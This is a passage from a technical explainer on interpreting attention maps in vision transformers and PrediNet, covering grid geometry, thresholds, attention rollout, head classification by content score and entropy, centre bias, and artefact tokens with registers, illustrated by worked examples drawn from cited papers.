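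Three of the five window positions along a side match a cell exactly, and the other two cover half of one cell and half of the next. Of the 25 windows in the whole image, 3 × 3 = 9 match a cell, 12 cover half of each of two cells, and 4 cover one corner of each of four cells. A mask will look like attention to half an object if its bright spot is on one of the 12, or to a corner if it is on one of the 4.

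The halves and corners therefore probably reflect the grid in part. This is an inference from the geometry, not a finding of Shanahan and colleagues. It also assumes that the shapes stay in their cells, which is uncertain for the task with four answers about colour and shape, where the paper describes the two objects as "randomly placed". The grid doesn't force any head to attend to a half, since a window that matches the whole cell is always available, and half a shape may be useful for telling shapes apart. Retraining the network with windows 3 pixels apart would help to test the inference, because it would make quarter steps available. If heads still attended to exact halves, the grid would be a weaker explanation.

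The count also gives a baseline for the main finding. If the bright spots fell on windows at random, 9 in 25, or 36%, would be centred on a cell. Shanahan and colleagues report that most of the attention went to object centres, which is more than random placement would produce.

### Why the mean position misleads

Even with 64 masks per image, replacing each map with a dot at the mask's mean position can be misleading. For the previous section's mask, which is split between opposite corners, the dot lands at (0.4, 0.4). The window at those co-ordinates covers pixels 12 to 23 in both directions, which is the middle cell. In an image with only two shapes, that cell will often be empty.

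Other masks give the same dot, so the table adds a measure of spread, √(Σ aᵢdᵢ²), where dᵢ is the distance of position i from the mean.

| Mask | Mean position | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| All the weight on the middle position | (0.4, 0.4) | 0 |
| Equal weight on all 25 positions | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 |
| Half on the top left, half on the bottom right | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.57 |

A dot can therefore replace the heat map only when the spread is close to 0. Otherwise the reader needs the map, because weight in two spots and weight all over the image can give the same spread.

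### Colour scales and thresholds

Plotting functions usually give the smallest value in a map the darkest colour and the largest the brightest. A PrediNet mask whose weights run from 0.038 to 0.042 is almost perfectly even, since equal weights would all be 0.04. But on this scale it looks as vivid as a mask that runs from 0 to 0.9, so the reader mistakes a diffuse head for a focal one.

A shared scale prevents this. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) pools the values of a set of maps, picks a low and a high percentile of the pool, and rescales every map between these two limits. With limits of 0.02 and 0.5, the even mask would fall between 0.04 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and appear as a uniform dark grey. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) takes its percentiles from each attribution map separately. It sets everything below the 80th percentile to the lowest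 colour and everything above the 99th to the highest. This makes a single picture clearer, but nearly every map has a fifth of its area lit, so readers can't compare how focused two maps are from the pictures.

The choice of colours matters less. *FM-G-CAM* (2023) offers the opinion that the "viridis" palette is better than the rainbow-like "jet", whose many colours can confuse viewers. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews experiments in which people worked with such maps. In one, ordinary heat maps led to more accurate decisions than a red and blue code, but the review concludes that the effect of the display seems small.

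Thresholds hide more than palettes do. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) uses a popular tool with a "discard ratio" of 0.8, which removes the lowest 80% of the weights to make the map crisper. On a 14 × 14 grid, that leaves 39 patches. The map looks crisp whether those patches hold nearly all of the weight or, because the mask is almost even, little more than 20% of it. Readers could tell these cases apart if the caption gave the share of weight left after the cut. Mott and colleagues had better grounds for their cut-off, because their agents played just as well without the faint weights.

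Another rule adapts the cut-off to each head. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, keep only values at least K standard deviations above the head's mean. This favours small areas of high weight over large areas of even weight. Suppose a mask of 25 positions has 1/9 of its weight on each of nine positions that cover a large object. The mean is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.053. With K = 1, the cut-off is 0.093 and the map shows the whole object, but with K = 2, the cut-off is 0.147 and the map is blank.

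### Combining heads and images

A vision transformer has too many heads to show in one figure, so many papers merge them. Suppose one of 12 heads gives patch A a weight of 0.9 and the others give it nothing, while all 12 give patch B a weight of 0.1. The average is 0.075 for A and 0.1 for B, which makes B look more important and hides the one head that focuses strongly on A. The maximum is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, which preserves the focused head but doesn't show that all 12 heads attend to B. The minimum is 0 for A and 0.1 for B.

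*Image Compression using only Attention based Neural Networks* (2023) compares the first two options across heads and layers. Its averaged maps show where attention stays high throughout, while its maximum maps show every place that receives attention at some point and are harder to interpret. Ayyar and colleagues argue that averaging lets flat heads dilute strong ones, so they filter each head separately and then weight it by its largest value, which reduces the influence of flat heads. Finding out what a particular head does still requires looking at its separate map.

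Merging masks can also hide which objects a PrediNet head compares. For Ms. Pac-Man, Shanahan and colleagues overlay each head's two masks on one frame. If both masks are drawn in the same colour, the picture looks the same whether one mask is on object A and the other on object B, or each mask is split between A and B. In the first case the head compares A with B, but in the second it compares two identical blends of A and B, so every difference is 0. Drawing the masks in different colours or in separate pictures shows which case it is.

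Averaging one head's masks over many images shows whether the head puts more weight on certain locations, but it doesn't distinguish a diffuse head from one that tracks an object. If the object appears equally often in each of nine cells and the mask always concentrates on the object's cell, the average is about 0.11 per cell, the same as for a head that always spreads its weight evenly over all nine. The entropy of the individual masks distinguishes the two, since it is near 0 for the head that tracks the object and about 2.2 nats for the diffuse head.

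Some researchers use the average attention map as a baseline. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), the vision model attended to the same few tokens in many images, and artefact tokens can contribute to this pattern. To remove it, the paper subtracts each layer's average map from each image's map and sets negative values to zero, which leaves the attention specific to that image. A head that always puts 0.3 of its weight on the middle patch will then show nothing there, even if that patch is its main source, so the corrected map should appear next to the original.

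### Attention rollout: many layers in one map

The maps so far cover one layer at a time, so they don't show which input patches the information in a late-layer patch came from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* to trace that information back to the input. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout for the attention maps in their vision transformer paper.

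Rollout starts with the attention matrix W of each layer, averaged over the heads. Because each layer adds its heads' output to the existing tokens V, these would become V + WV = (W + I)V if the values were simply the tokens themselves, where I is the identity matrix. Halving this makes each row add up to 1 again. The rollout R of a model with L layers is the product of the halved matrices:

A⁽ˡ⁾ = 0.5 W⁽ˡ⁾ + 0.5 I,  R = A⁽ᴸ⁾ A⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ A⁽¹⁾.

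A made-up model has two layers and three tokens, [CLS] and the patches P and Q. In the first layer, every token gives weights of 0.1 to [CLS], 0.1 to P and 0.8 to Q. In the second layer, [CLS] gives 0.1 to itself, 0.8 to P and 0.1 to Q, so a map of the last layer shows P eight times as bright as Q. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix gives the first four rows of the table.

| Row | from [CLS] | from P | from Q |
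|---|---|---|---|
| A⁽¹⁾, [CLS] | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| A⁽¹⁾, P | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| A⁽¹⁾, Q | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| A⁽²⁾, [CLS] | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| R, [CLS] | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.425 |

Three paths lead from Q to the final [CLS] token. The path through the [CLS] token of the first layer contributes 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22, the path through P contributes 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, and the path through Q itself contributes 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. These sum to 0.425, so Q is now brighter than P. Much of the information the last layer drew from P had come from Q one layer earlier.

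Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from a token back to each input. A path then contributes its smallest weight rather than the product of its weights. In the example, Q gets 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.85 and P gets 0.50. The amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so the method is slow for a model with 197 tokens.

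Rollout relies on strong simplifications. It omits the value and output matrices, the normalisation steps, and the small networks that process each token between attention layers, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. The problem of short vectors therefore returns, because rollout counts a large weight on a nearly empty vector in full at every layer. Rollout also assumes an equal split between old and new content, but the real proportion can differ between layers and tokens. Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise caution for such reasons, although in most of their comparisons rollout matched the effect of removing words better than raw attention did.

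The heat map can also become less informative in deep models, because multiplying many matrices whose rows add up to 1 tends to make the rows of the product alike. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. It is 0 when all rows are identical, and the coefficient of a product is at most the product of the individual matrices' coefficients. In the example, the first layer has a coefficient of 0.5. Twelve such layers would bring it below 0.0003, and the map for the [CLS] token would be practically the same as the map for any patch. A real model need not shrink the differences so quickly, but the rows did grow more alike with depth in transformers that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict age from blood chemistry and similar measurements. They stress that this alone is not evidence that a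 model has learned anything.

*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) finds similar signs in rollout plots for six language models, where the weight is concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and differs little from one sentence to another. Neither result comes from images, but both suggest checking a vision transformer by drawing the rollout for a few patches and a few unrelated photographs as well. If the maps hardly change, they reflect the averaging more than the image.

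A rollout map also doesn't show what a particular head does, because the standard version averages the heads before multiplying. Ayyar and colleagues keep the heads separate by multiplying the matrices of head 1 in every layer, then those of head 2, and so on. This avoids the averaging, but head 1 in one layer has no special connection to head 1 in the next. Each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads before passing them on, so the resulting map follows a path that the model doesn't use in isolation.

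Rollout also does not depend on the class. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, it estimates what reaches the [CLS] token whichever class scores highest, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gets one map for both. Ayyar and colleagues offer a variant that multiplies each layer's attention by the gradient of the chosen class's score, which measures how sensitive the score is to each attention weight. The resulting map can differ between dog and cat, but it reflects these gradients as well as attention.

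## Sorting heads by what they attend to: object centres, parts and background

A base-size vision transformer has 144 heads and a PrediNet produces 64 masks per image, so few people look at every heat map. Researchers sort the heads into types, such as heads that attend to whole objects, to parts of objects or to the background. They can do this by eye when the images are simple and there are few maps. With more maps they need a score, which is only meaningful when compared with the score of a mask that doesn't respond to the objects.

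### Head types in the PrediNet

Shanahan and colleagues first looked at the masks. They trained each network on one task, and their main figure shows the first four heads of two networks. One network had learned to decide whether two shapes are the same, and the other whether the shape in the top row occurs again among the three in the bottom row. Most of the attention fell on the centres of single shapes, and some on halves or corners. In many heads, the two masks fell on two different shapes. Some heads had diffuse masks, which can cover the whole background or two identical shapes at once.

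The head's equations explain how one mask can cover two identical shapes. If the shapes have the same features, their keys differ only in the part that comes from the co-ordinates. A query that doesn't use this part gives both shapes the same score and so the same weight. If each gets half, the weighted sum is 0.5f + 0.5f = f, where f is the features of each shape. The head then passes on the same colour and form as it would for a single shape, but with a position halfway between the two. To attend to only one shape, the query has to use the co-ordinates. Empty windows are also alike, so a mask can spread over the background in the same way and pass on the features of an empty window.

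The evidence from Ms. Pac-Man is weaker. Shanahan and colleagues show four of the agent's 16 heads on five frames, spaced about 20 frames apart. They judge that the heads clearly attend to objects that matter in the game. But they chose which agent and heads to show, and they did not score the masks. The pictures show that such heads exist in a game-playing agent, but not how common they are among the other 12 heads or in other training runs.

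### The content score

For the coloured shapes, Shanahan and colleagues also measured how much of each mask lies on objects. They made a second grid for every image, with one mark for each of the 25 windows. A window gets a 1 if an object takes up more than 90% of its pixels, a 0 if it contains no object, and 0.5 otherwise. The content score of a mask is the sum of its weights, each multiplied by the mark of its window:

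content score = Σ aᵢcᵢ,

where aᵢ is the weight and cᵢ the mark of window i. A mask with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on windows marked 1, 0.5 and 0 scores 0.6 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.75.

They computed the score for both masks of every head on 1,000 training images. In some heads, both masks consistently attended to objects. In others, the masks attended to a mix of object and background. Held-out shapes gave similar results, so the pattern does not depend on the particular training shapes. The heads that consistently attended to objects also had larger weights leading into the network's final classifier. This suggests that the classifier relies on them more, although a weight's effect also depends on the size of the numbers it multiplies.

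A content score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose two shapes sit in opposite corners of the 3 × 3 grid, and each counts as filling its 12-pixel cell. Each shape then fills one window completely and three others in part, which gives marks of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, or 5 for the whole image. An even mask has a weight of 0.04 on every window, so it scores 0.04 × 5 = 0.20 without singling out anything.

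This baseline changes with the layout. If one of the two shapes moves to the middle cell, it touches nine windows instead of four, and the even mask scores 0.28. With three shapes along the bottom edge and one in a top corner, as can happen in the task about the bottom row, the even mask scores 0.40. A head that scores 0.40 is well above the baseline on the first image but no better than an even mask on the last. Subtracting the even mask's score from the head's score on each image makes heads from different tasks comparable.

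If only coloured pixels counted towards the 90% threshold, no window could pass it. The training shapes are pentominoes, made of five equal squares joined at their edges. The smallest square frame that can hold a pentomino is 3 × 3, so the shape covers at most 5/9, or 56%, of its cell. Every window containing part of a shape would therefore get 0.5, and no mask could score higher. Shanahan and colleagues describe masks on objects as scoring close to 1, so they presumably counted the whole frame around each shape.

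Even a tight bounding box would not always be enough, because a U-shaped pentomino is only two squares high and its box covers two thirds of the cell. Anyone repeating the measurement should state which pixels count as object, since the choice also affects the baseline. If only coloured pixels count, the even mask's score for the two corner shapes drops from 0.20 to at most 0.16.

The score also gives the same value to masks of different types. The table reuses the image with two corner shapes and adds each mask's entropy in nats.

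| Mask | Content score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the weight on one shape | 1 | 0 |
| Half the weight on each shape | 1 | 0.69 |
| All the weight on a window that covers half of one shape | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half on one shape, half on an empty window | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Even over the 17 empty windows | 0 | 2.83 |
| Even over all 25 windows | 0.20 | 3.22 |

A score of 0.5 can come from a head that attends to part of an object or from one that divides its weight between object and background. Entropy distinguishes these two cases here, and it also distinguishes a mask on one shape from a mask on two. We can sort most heads by computing the score and the entropy over many images, and we can use heat maps to sort the rest.

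### Objects or places

A head can get a high content score without responding to objects if it always attends to a place where objects tend to be. To check for this, Shanahan and colleagues replaced the marks with a different location number for each window and again summed the weighted values. If the result hardly changes from image to image, the head may be attending to a fixed place. They found that most heads' masks did not consistently attend to specific locations. For those heads, attending to a fixed place cannot explain a consistently high content score, because the shapes appear in different cells.

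This position score has the same weakness as the mean position. If the windows are numbered 0 to 24, row by row, an even mask and a mask with all its weight on the middle window both score 12 on every image. The scale is also uneven, because a step to the right changes the score by 1 and a step down by 5. Tracking the mask's average x and y co-ordinates fixes the scale, and the entropy again separates diffuse heads from fixed ones.

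The same distinction applies to vision transformers. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) sorted heads by the similarity of their attention patterns and found that patterns unrelated to the picture's content are often in the lower layers and content-dependent ones often in the higher layers. One head in the first layer behaved the same way whatever the image. A content score for such a head mostly measures where objects tend to be in the test photographs.

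### Key points, figures and background in DINO

The DINO maps that Caron and colleagues published in 2021 separated objects from their surroundings and looked rather like human attention. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) write in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* that this resemblance had not been validated quantitatively. They tested it with eye movements recorded from 104 adults and children as they watched a 77-second video made of 12 short clips with human characters.

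Yamamoto and colleagues trained 36 vision transformers on the same 1.3 million photographs, 18 with DINO and 18 with class labels. The models had 4, 8 or 12 layers, with six heads per layer. They fed in the video frame by frame, smoothed each head's [CLS] map, and took its brightest point as the head's gaze point. They measured the distance between a head and a person the same way as between two people, by taking the median distance between their gaze points over the whole video.

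They compared the five best heads of each model with the typical human viewer. For the 12-layer DINO models, these heads were about as close to the typical viewer as adults without autism were, with no significant difference (p = 0.10). The best heads of all the other vision transformers were significantly further away. Models trained with labels did worse than DINO models of the same design and size, so the difference must come from the training method. But the result concerns only the five best of 72 heads, and finding no significant difference does not prove that there is none. In a second set of 200 video clips, the match held for dramas with human actors but was weaker for animation and weakest for nature films.

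To see whether the heads form types, Yamamoto and colleagues took two layers from each of their 8-layer and 12-layer DINO models, choosing the layers whose maps came closest to human gaze. There were six models of each depth and six heads per layer, which gave 144 heads. They compared the heads' maps over all the video frames by cosine similarity, which is high when two maps put their weight in the same places, and grouped heads with similar maps. Of 24 statistical criteria for the number of groups, more supported three than any other number.

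| Group | Heads | Share | Where the attention falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key points | 24 | 17% | faces, with a peak on the main character's face |
| Whole figures | 92 | 64% | the bodies of the characters, with sharp outlines |
| Background | 28 | 19% | the rest of the scene, often the edges of walls and ceilings |

These groups resemble the parts, objects and background of the PrediNet's masks, though the method was different. A content score measures how well a mask fits known object outlines. Yamamoto and colleagues grouped the maps first and then named the groups by looking at them, so the three types do not depend on how someone marked the objects. The shares apply only to the four layers they selected, and other layers may contain a different mixture.

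In three clips with hand-marked faces, the brightest point of the key-point heads' maps was on a face 92% of the time, while adults without autism looked at faces 65% of the time. The brightest point was on the eyes about as often as the adults' gaze was (42% and 43%), but on the mouth far more often (32% and 12%). In 875 photographs of animals, it was on a face 85% of the time. "Key-point heads" is a better label than "face heads" because these heads also attended to the odd one out in simple displays without faces, where one item differed from the others in colour, size, shape or orientation. The heads' percentages depend only on the brightest point of each map, so they don't show how much of a head's weight lay on the rest of the figure.

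Yamamoto and colleagues guess that such heads develop because detecting a face gives a model a lot of information about which kind of photograph it has. Among 1,000 training photographs they inspected, 98 showed a recognisable human face and 388 an animal with a recognisable head and face, so a little under half contained a face of some kind. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries the most information, one bit, when yes and no are equally likely. They did not test this guess, which would require training on photographs with fewer faces.

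Other measurements support the finding that training affects how well heads pick out objects. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) averaged the last layer's [CLS] maps over the heads of several public models and marked every patch with above-average weight as object. They compared the marked area with the object's true outline by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. On 4,276 photographs, a model trained with class labels scored 38.2%, one trained with captions 47.1%, and DINOv2, a successor to DINO, 52.4%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison by Yamamoto and colleagues, because the models also differ in their training data and artefact tokens lower some of the scores.

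### Object-centred heads in Object-DINO

The groups so far are based on attention weights, but Rawlekar and colleagues sorted heads by the patch similarity maps described earlier. Their method, Object-DINO, turns each head's averaged similarity map into a list of numbers. It then uses k-means clustering to divide the lists from all heads and layers into five groups, so that each list is close to its group's average. Object-DINO treats the group with the most heads from the last layer as the object-centred one, though the soft attention mask of a head in this group may still fall on the background.

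They recorded how often each head ended up in the object-centred group across 4,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Four of the last layer's 12 heads were usually outside the group. In an example photograph of a man, two of these heads missed parts of him, and the other two included a large part of the background. Many heads in the three layers before the last belonged to the group.

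Part of this result follows from the selection rule. The rule picks the group with the most last-layer heads, so the last layer is likely to appear strongly object-centred whatever that group attends to. If most last-layer heads had represented the background, the rule would have picked a background group. The presence of heads from earlier layers is more informative, because the rule doesn't require it. The number of groups is also somewhat arbitrary. Rawlekar and colleagues tried between three and ten groups, and their measure of separation between groups stayed between 1.717 and 1.737, with the best value at five. These differences are so small that they give little reason to prefer five types of head to three or eight.

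Using the selected heads produced the gains in finding objects mentioned earlier. These are measured by CorLoc, the share of photographs in which the predicted box overlaps a true one with an intersection over union above 0.5. The largest gain was 12.4 points, from 18.3% to 30.7%, for DINOv2 on one benchmark. The best result for any model with the selected heads was 36.0%. Absolute values depend heavily on the procedure that turns features into boxes. With a different procedure and their own DINOv2 model, Nozawa and colleagues report 58.6% on a benchmark where Rawlekar and colleagues started from 16.2%.

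With DINOv3, the next model in the series, keeping only the object-centred heads of the last layer raised CorLoc from 26.0% to 27.5% on the older of two benchmarks from PASCAL VOC, another photograph collection. Adding the object-centred heads of earlier layers raised it to 30.8%. Including the earlier layers therefore helped more than leaving out the noisy heads. The full method also replaces the original procedure's key features with all three similarities, so the choice of heads may not account for the entire gain.

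### Ranking foreground above background

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, propose a score that uses the actual weights and has a built-in baseline. They studied the vision transformers that supply images to large language models. For each head, they sum each column of the attention matrix to get the attention each patch receives. They use object outlines to label each patch as foreground or background, according to which covers most of it.

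Their score starts from the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen foreground patch receives more attention than a randomly chosen background patch, counting a tie as half. A value of 1 means every foreground patch ranks above every background patch, 0 means the reverse, and an even mask gets 0.5 whatever the size of the object. In the earlier attention matrix example, the four patches received 1.3 (A), 1.2 (B), 1.45 (C) and 0.45 (D). If an object covers B and C, there are four foreground-background pairs to compare. B ranks below A but above D, and C ranks above both, so the AUROC is 3/4 = 0.75.

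The AUROC depends only on the ranking. If the object covers A and C instead, both rank above B and D, so the AUROC is 1. But the object receives only 2.75 of the total of 4.4, or 63%, and A is only 0.1 ahead of B. A high AUROC shows that a head generally ranks foreground patches above background patches, but not that it gives the background little weight.

Since a head may favour either the object or the background, He and colleagues take the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. The result runs from 0.5 for no separation to 1 for complete separation. Its average over all images, layers and heads is the SHS-Index (semantic head specialisation). The index measures how strongly a model's heads separate objects from background, but it doesn't show how many heads favour each. Sorting individual heads requires the original AUROC.

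He and colleagues used the index to compare full attention, where every patch can attend to every other, with chunk-window attention, which needs less computation because most layers let a patch attend only to patches in its own block. They trained two 32-layer models that differed only in the type of attention. With full attention, some heads attended mostly to objects and others to the background. With chunk windows, the maps looked more alike and showed traces of the block boundaries. The SHS-Index was 0.606 for full attention and 0.577 for chunk windows. Letting the windows overlap raised the chunk-window score to 0.588, and ordering the patches so that neighbours in the image stayed close together in the sequence raised it further to 0.600.

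The same contrast appeared in 16 public models. The index averaged about 0.631 in the 11 with full attention and 0.585 in the five with chunk windows, with no overlap between the groups. In the controlled models, a higher index correlated with better average results on 22 benchmarks (0.858). He and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that specialised heads cause the better results, because a change in the attention pattern can affect both.

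All these averages are much closer to 0.5 than to 1, partly because they include every head in every layer, so a few highly specialised heads can have little effect on them. Choosing the larger value for each image, however, raises the average. Suppose one head has an AUROC of 0.7 on every photograph, and another alternates between 0.7 and 0.3. Both would have an average score of 0.7, although only the first consistently favours objects. Even a head that is unrelated to the objects will score above 0.5, because chance moves its AUROC above or below 0.5 on any given photograph.

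He and colleagues separately show maps in which the same head keeps its preference across all the images they analysed. In other models, a head's type may depend on the scene. *GazeFlow* (2026) describes a model that predicts where the wearer of a head-mounted camera will look. For each head that attends to the video image, the paper measures the share of attention on the hand, on the object in use and on the rest of the scene. The heads form three groups, one focused on the hand, one on the object and one on both, but the grouping varies with the action in the video. A label such as "object head" should therefore be given with the range of images it is based on.

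### The pull of the image centre

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the picture, so a head that simply favours the middle will appear to favour objects, sometimes strongly, even if it doesn't respond to them. Suppose a photograph has 14 × 14 patches, an object fills the central 8 × 8, and a head always spreads its attention evenly over the central 10 × 10, whatever the photograph shows. The head puts 64% of its weight on the object, although the object covers only 33% of the picture. Its AUROC is also high. Of the 132 background patches, 96 receive no attention and rank below every object patch. The other 36 tie with the object patches and count half, so the AUROC is (96 + 18)/132 = 0.86.

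Nozawa and colleagues found signs of a preference for the centre of the picture in DINOv2. They averaged the [CLS] maps of each of the last layer's 16 heads over the validation photographs of ImageNet, where most pictures have one main subject. In nearly all the heads, the average attention was concentrated around the centre. The average maps alone don't show why, because a head that follows objects would produce the same result if most objects are in the centre. Another hint comes from a photograph of several doughnuts in front of a box, where all the heads attend at least partly to the box. Nozawa and colleagues suspect that this is because part of the box is in the middle of the picture.

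Any score in this section could reflect a head's response to the particular photograph or just the usual position of objects. To separate the two, each mask can be scored against the object outline from its own photograph and then against outlines from other, randomly chosen photographs. If a head has 0.6 of its weight inside the right outlines and 0.5 inside the borrowed ones, most of its score comes from the usual position of objects, and only 0.1 reflects a response to the particular photograph. The borrowed outlines also correct for the way the SHS-Index rises by chance. Another control is to crop the photographs so that the objects lie off centre and check whether the masks move with them.

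The key-point heads of Yamamoto and colleagues pass an informal version of the second test. In one clip, two boys are talking, and the boy on the left is closer to the middle of the screen. Human viewers looked at him first, then switched back and forth between the two. The heads attended mainly to the boy on the right, whose face was larger and turned towards the camera. A preference for the centre would have favoured the boy on the left. One clip is not much evidence, but it suggests that the heads were responding to the faces rather than their position. The objection applies less to PrediNet's masks, because its shapes are not concentrated in the middle of the grid and most of its heads attend to no fixed place.

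Nozawa and colleagues then changed the training so that heads would attend to more of the image. DINOv2 trains two copies of a model, a student and a teacher, and the student is trained to match the teacher's output when the two are given different versions of a photograph. The new training adds two loss functions, which are penalties to be reduced during training. Both start with a random box in the photograph, so neither needs labels or outlines.

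For the inside-focus loss, the teacher sees only the contents of the box, while the student sees the whole photograph. The procedure keeps only the five heads in the student's last layer with the most attention inside the box. It sets the output of the other 11 to zero and multiplies the output of the five by 16/5 to compensate. The student can then match the teacher only if those five heads carry the information about the box. For the outside-focus loss, the teacher sees the photograph with the box blanked out, and the student keeps the five heads with the most attention outside it.

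The table shows results for large models that Nozawa and colleagues trained from scratch on ImageNet, all with registers, extra tokens that take over the role of artefact tokens. The first results column measures how well the last layer's [CLS] maps outline objects when averaged. The other two give the share of photographs classified correctly, one using a vote of the 20 most similar training photographs and the other using a simple classifier trained on the model's features.

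| Training | mIoU | Vote of similar photographs | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 63.67% | 81.7% | 82.6% |
| With inside-focus loss | 63.93% | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| With outside-focus loss | 63.65% | 79.7% | 81.7% |
| With both | 67.29% | 80.3% | 81.8% |

Each loss alone left the outlines about as good as before, because gains in one part of the image cancelled out declines in another. The inside-focus loss made the outlines more accurate near the edges of the photographs and less accurate in the middle. The outside-focus loss improved them in a ring around the centre. With both losses, most of the damage in the middle disappeared and the average rose by 3.6 points. Classification accuracy fell slightly in every case. Nozawa and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet's photographs usually have one dominant object near the centre, so a model that attends to the whole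 image is less specialised for them. The bias towards the centre may therefore help on the benchmark, even though it makes the heads harder to interpret.

Model size also matters. A base-size model with ordinary training already reached 68.32%, more than the large model with both new losses. Adding the new losses to the base-size model raised its score by only one point. The new losses also lengthened the large model's training from about 70 hours to 130.

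The heads also became more distinct. On a scale where an even mask has an entropy of 1, the average entropy of a single head fell from 0.88 to 0.75, so each head concentrated on a smaller area. The entropy of the heads' combined map fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, so together they still covered most of the image. In the photograph of the doughnuts, several heads now attended mainly to one doughnut each, and another attended to the box but not the doughnuts.

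The average maps suggest that many of the retrained heads each tend to attend to a particular area of the picture across the whole collection of photographs, in addition to any tendency to attend to certain content. A head that seems to select a doughnut may therefore be attending to the area where the doughnut lies, and may attend to a cup if one lies there in the next photograph. Moving the doughnut to another part of the picture would show whether the head follows it.

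## Telling real background attention from artefact tokens

In many vision transformers, a few patch tokens develop feature vectors several times longer than the rest and attract large attention weights whatever the patch shows. These artefact tokens usually fall on sky, walls or other plain background, so a bright spot on empty sky does not necessarily mean that the head responds to sky. A content score counts the weight on artefact tokens as attention to the background, which can make a head look like a background head when it is doing something else.

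### The discovery and the first remedy

DINO's clean maps turned out to be an exception. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) drew the last layer's [CLS] maps for DINOv2, for DeiT-III, which learns from class labels, and for OpenCLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions. The maps for all three models had isolated bright spots in the background. These spots coincided with output tokens of unusually large norm (vector length). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. The two groups were clearly separate, so Darcet and colleagues chose 150 as the cutoff, but they warned that other models may need a different value.

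In that model, the large norms appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. They occurred in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. The affected patches closely resembled their four neighbours, so the model could discard their content and lose little information.

To find out what the tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict various things from a single token.

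| Predicted from one token | Ordinary patch | Artefact token | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position (correct) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| The patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class (correct) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft (correct) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |

In the last row, a token that usually sits on plain background is far better for identifying the aircraft than a randomly chosen ordinary patch. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models reuse redundant patches to store and process information about the whole image.

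They gave the model extra tokens for this purpose, called registers. A register starts from a learned vector, like the [CLS] token, and takes part in every attention layer, but the model discards it at the end. In models trained with registers, the large norms moved from the patches to the registers. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, and Darcet and colleagues settled on four, which add less than 2% to the computation. With DINOv2 features, an existing method for finding objects without labels located 55.4% of them on one benchmark, up from 35.3% without registers. For OpenCLIP, the figure fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, although its maps also became cleaner.

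### Moving the tokens without retraining

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the cause inside models that were already trained. In a base-size OpenCLIP model, the large norms appeared after the small network that follows the attention step in layer 6, and the large attention weights appeared just after them. Fewer than ten of that network's hidden neurons were consistently very active on the affected patches.

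Jiang and colleagues then ranked the neurons in the layers up to that point by their average activity on artefact tokens and kept the top ten. For each neuron, they copied its highest activity to a patch of their choice and set its activity to zero everywhere else. The large norm and the attention moved to the chosen patch, and they could also arrange the artefacts in the shape of a heart. The same intervention on randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

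They also moved the artefacts out of the image tokens by appending a token of zeros and shifting the neurons' activity to it. This token acts as a register without any training. In DINOv2, this required shifting the activity of 45 neurons, and it improved the object-finding procedure from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers.

Another experiment confirmed that a patch loses its content when it becomes an artefact token. Writing a false label on an object misled CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP follows, in 50.5% of photographs. When Jiang and colleagues moved the artefacts onto the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as with the writing painted over (7.6%).

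### Five claims, retested

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) summarised the 2023 paper as five claims and tested them on more models, including Swin and PVT, two hierarchical designs that make the grid coarser in stages.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Artefacts in attention maps are tokens with large norms | Held for the giant DINOv2, but not for the large one |
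| Large norms emerge in large models | Held, but several small models have them too |
| They occur on patches that resemble their neighbours | Held for DINOv2 giant, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III; weak in Swin, absent in PVT |
| They hold little local and much global information | Mostly held for the same three; not for Swin or PVT |
| Registers clean the maps without loss of accuracy | Held, but tested only on DINOv2 |

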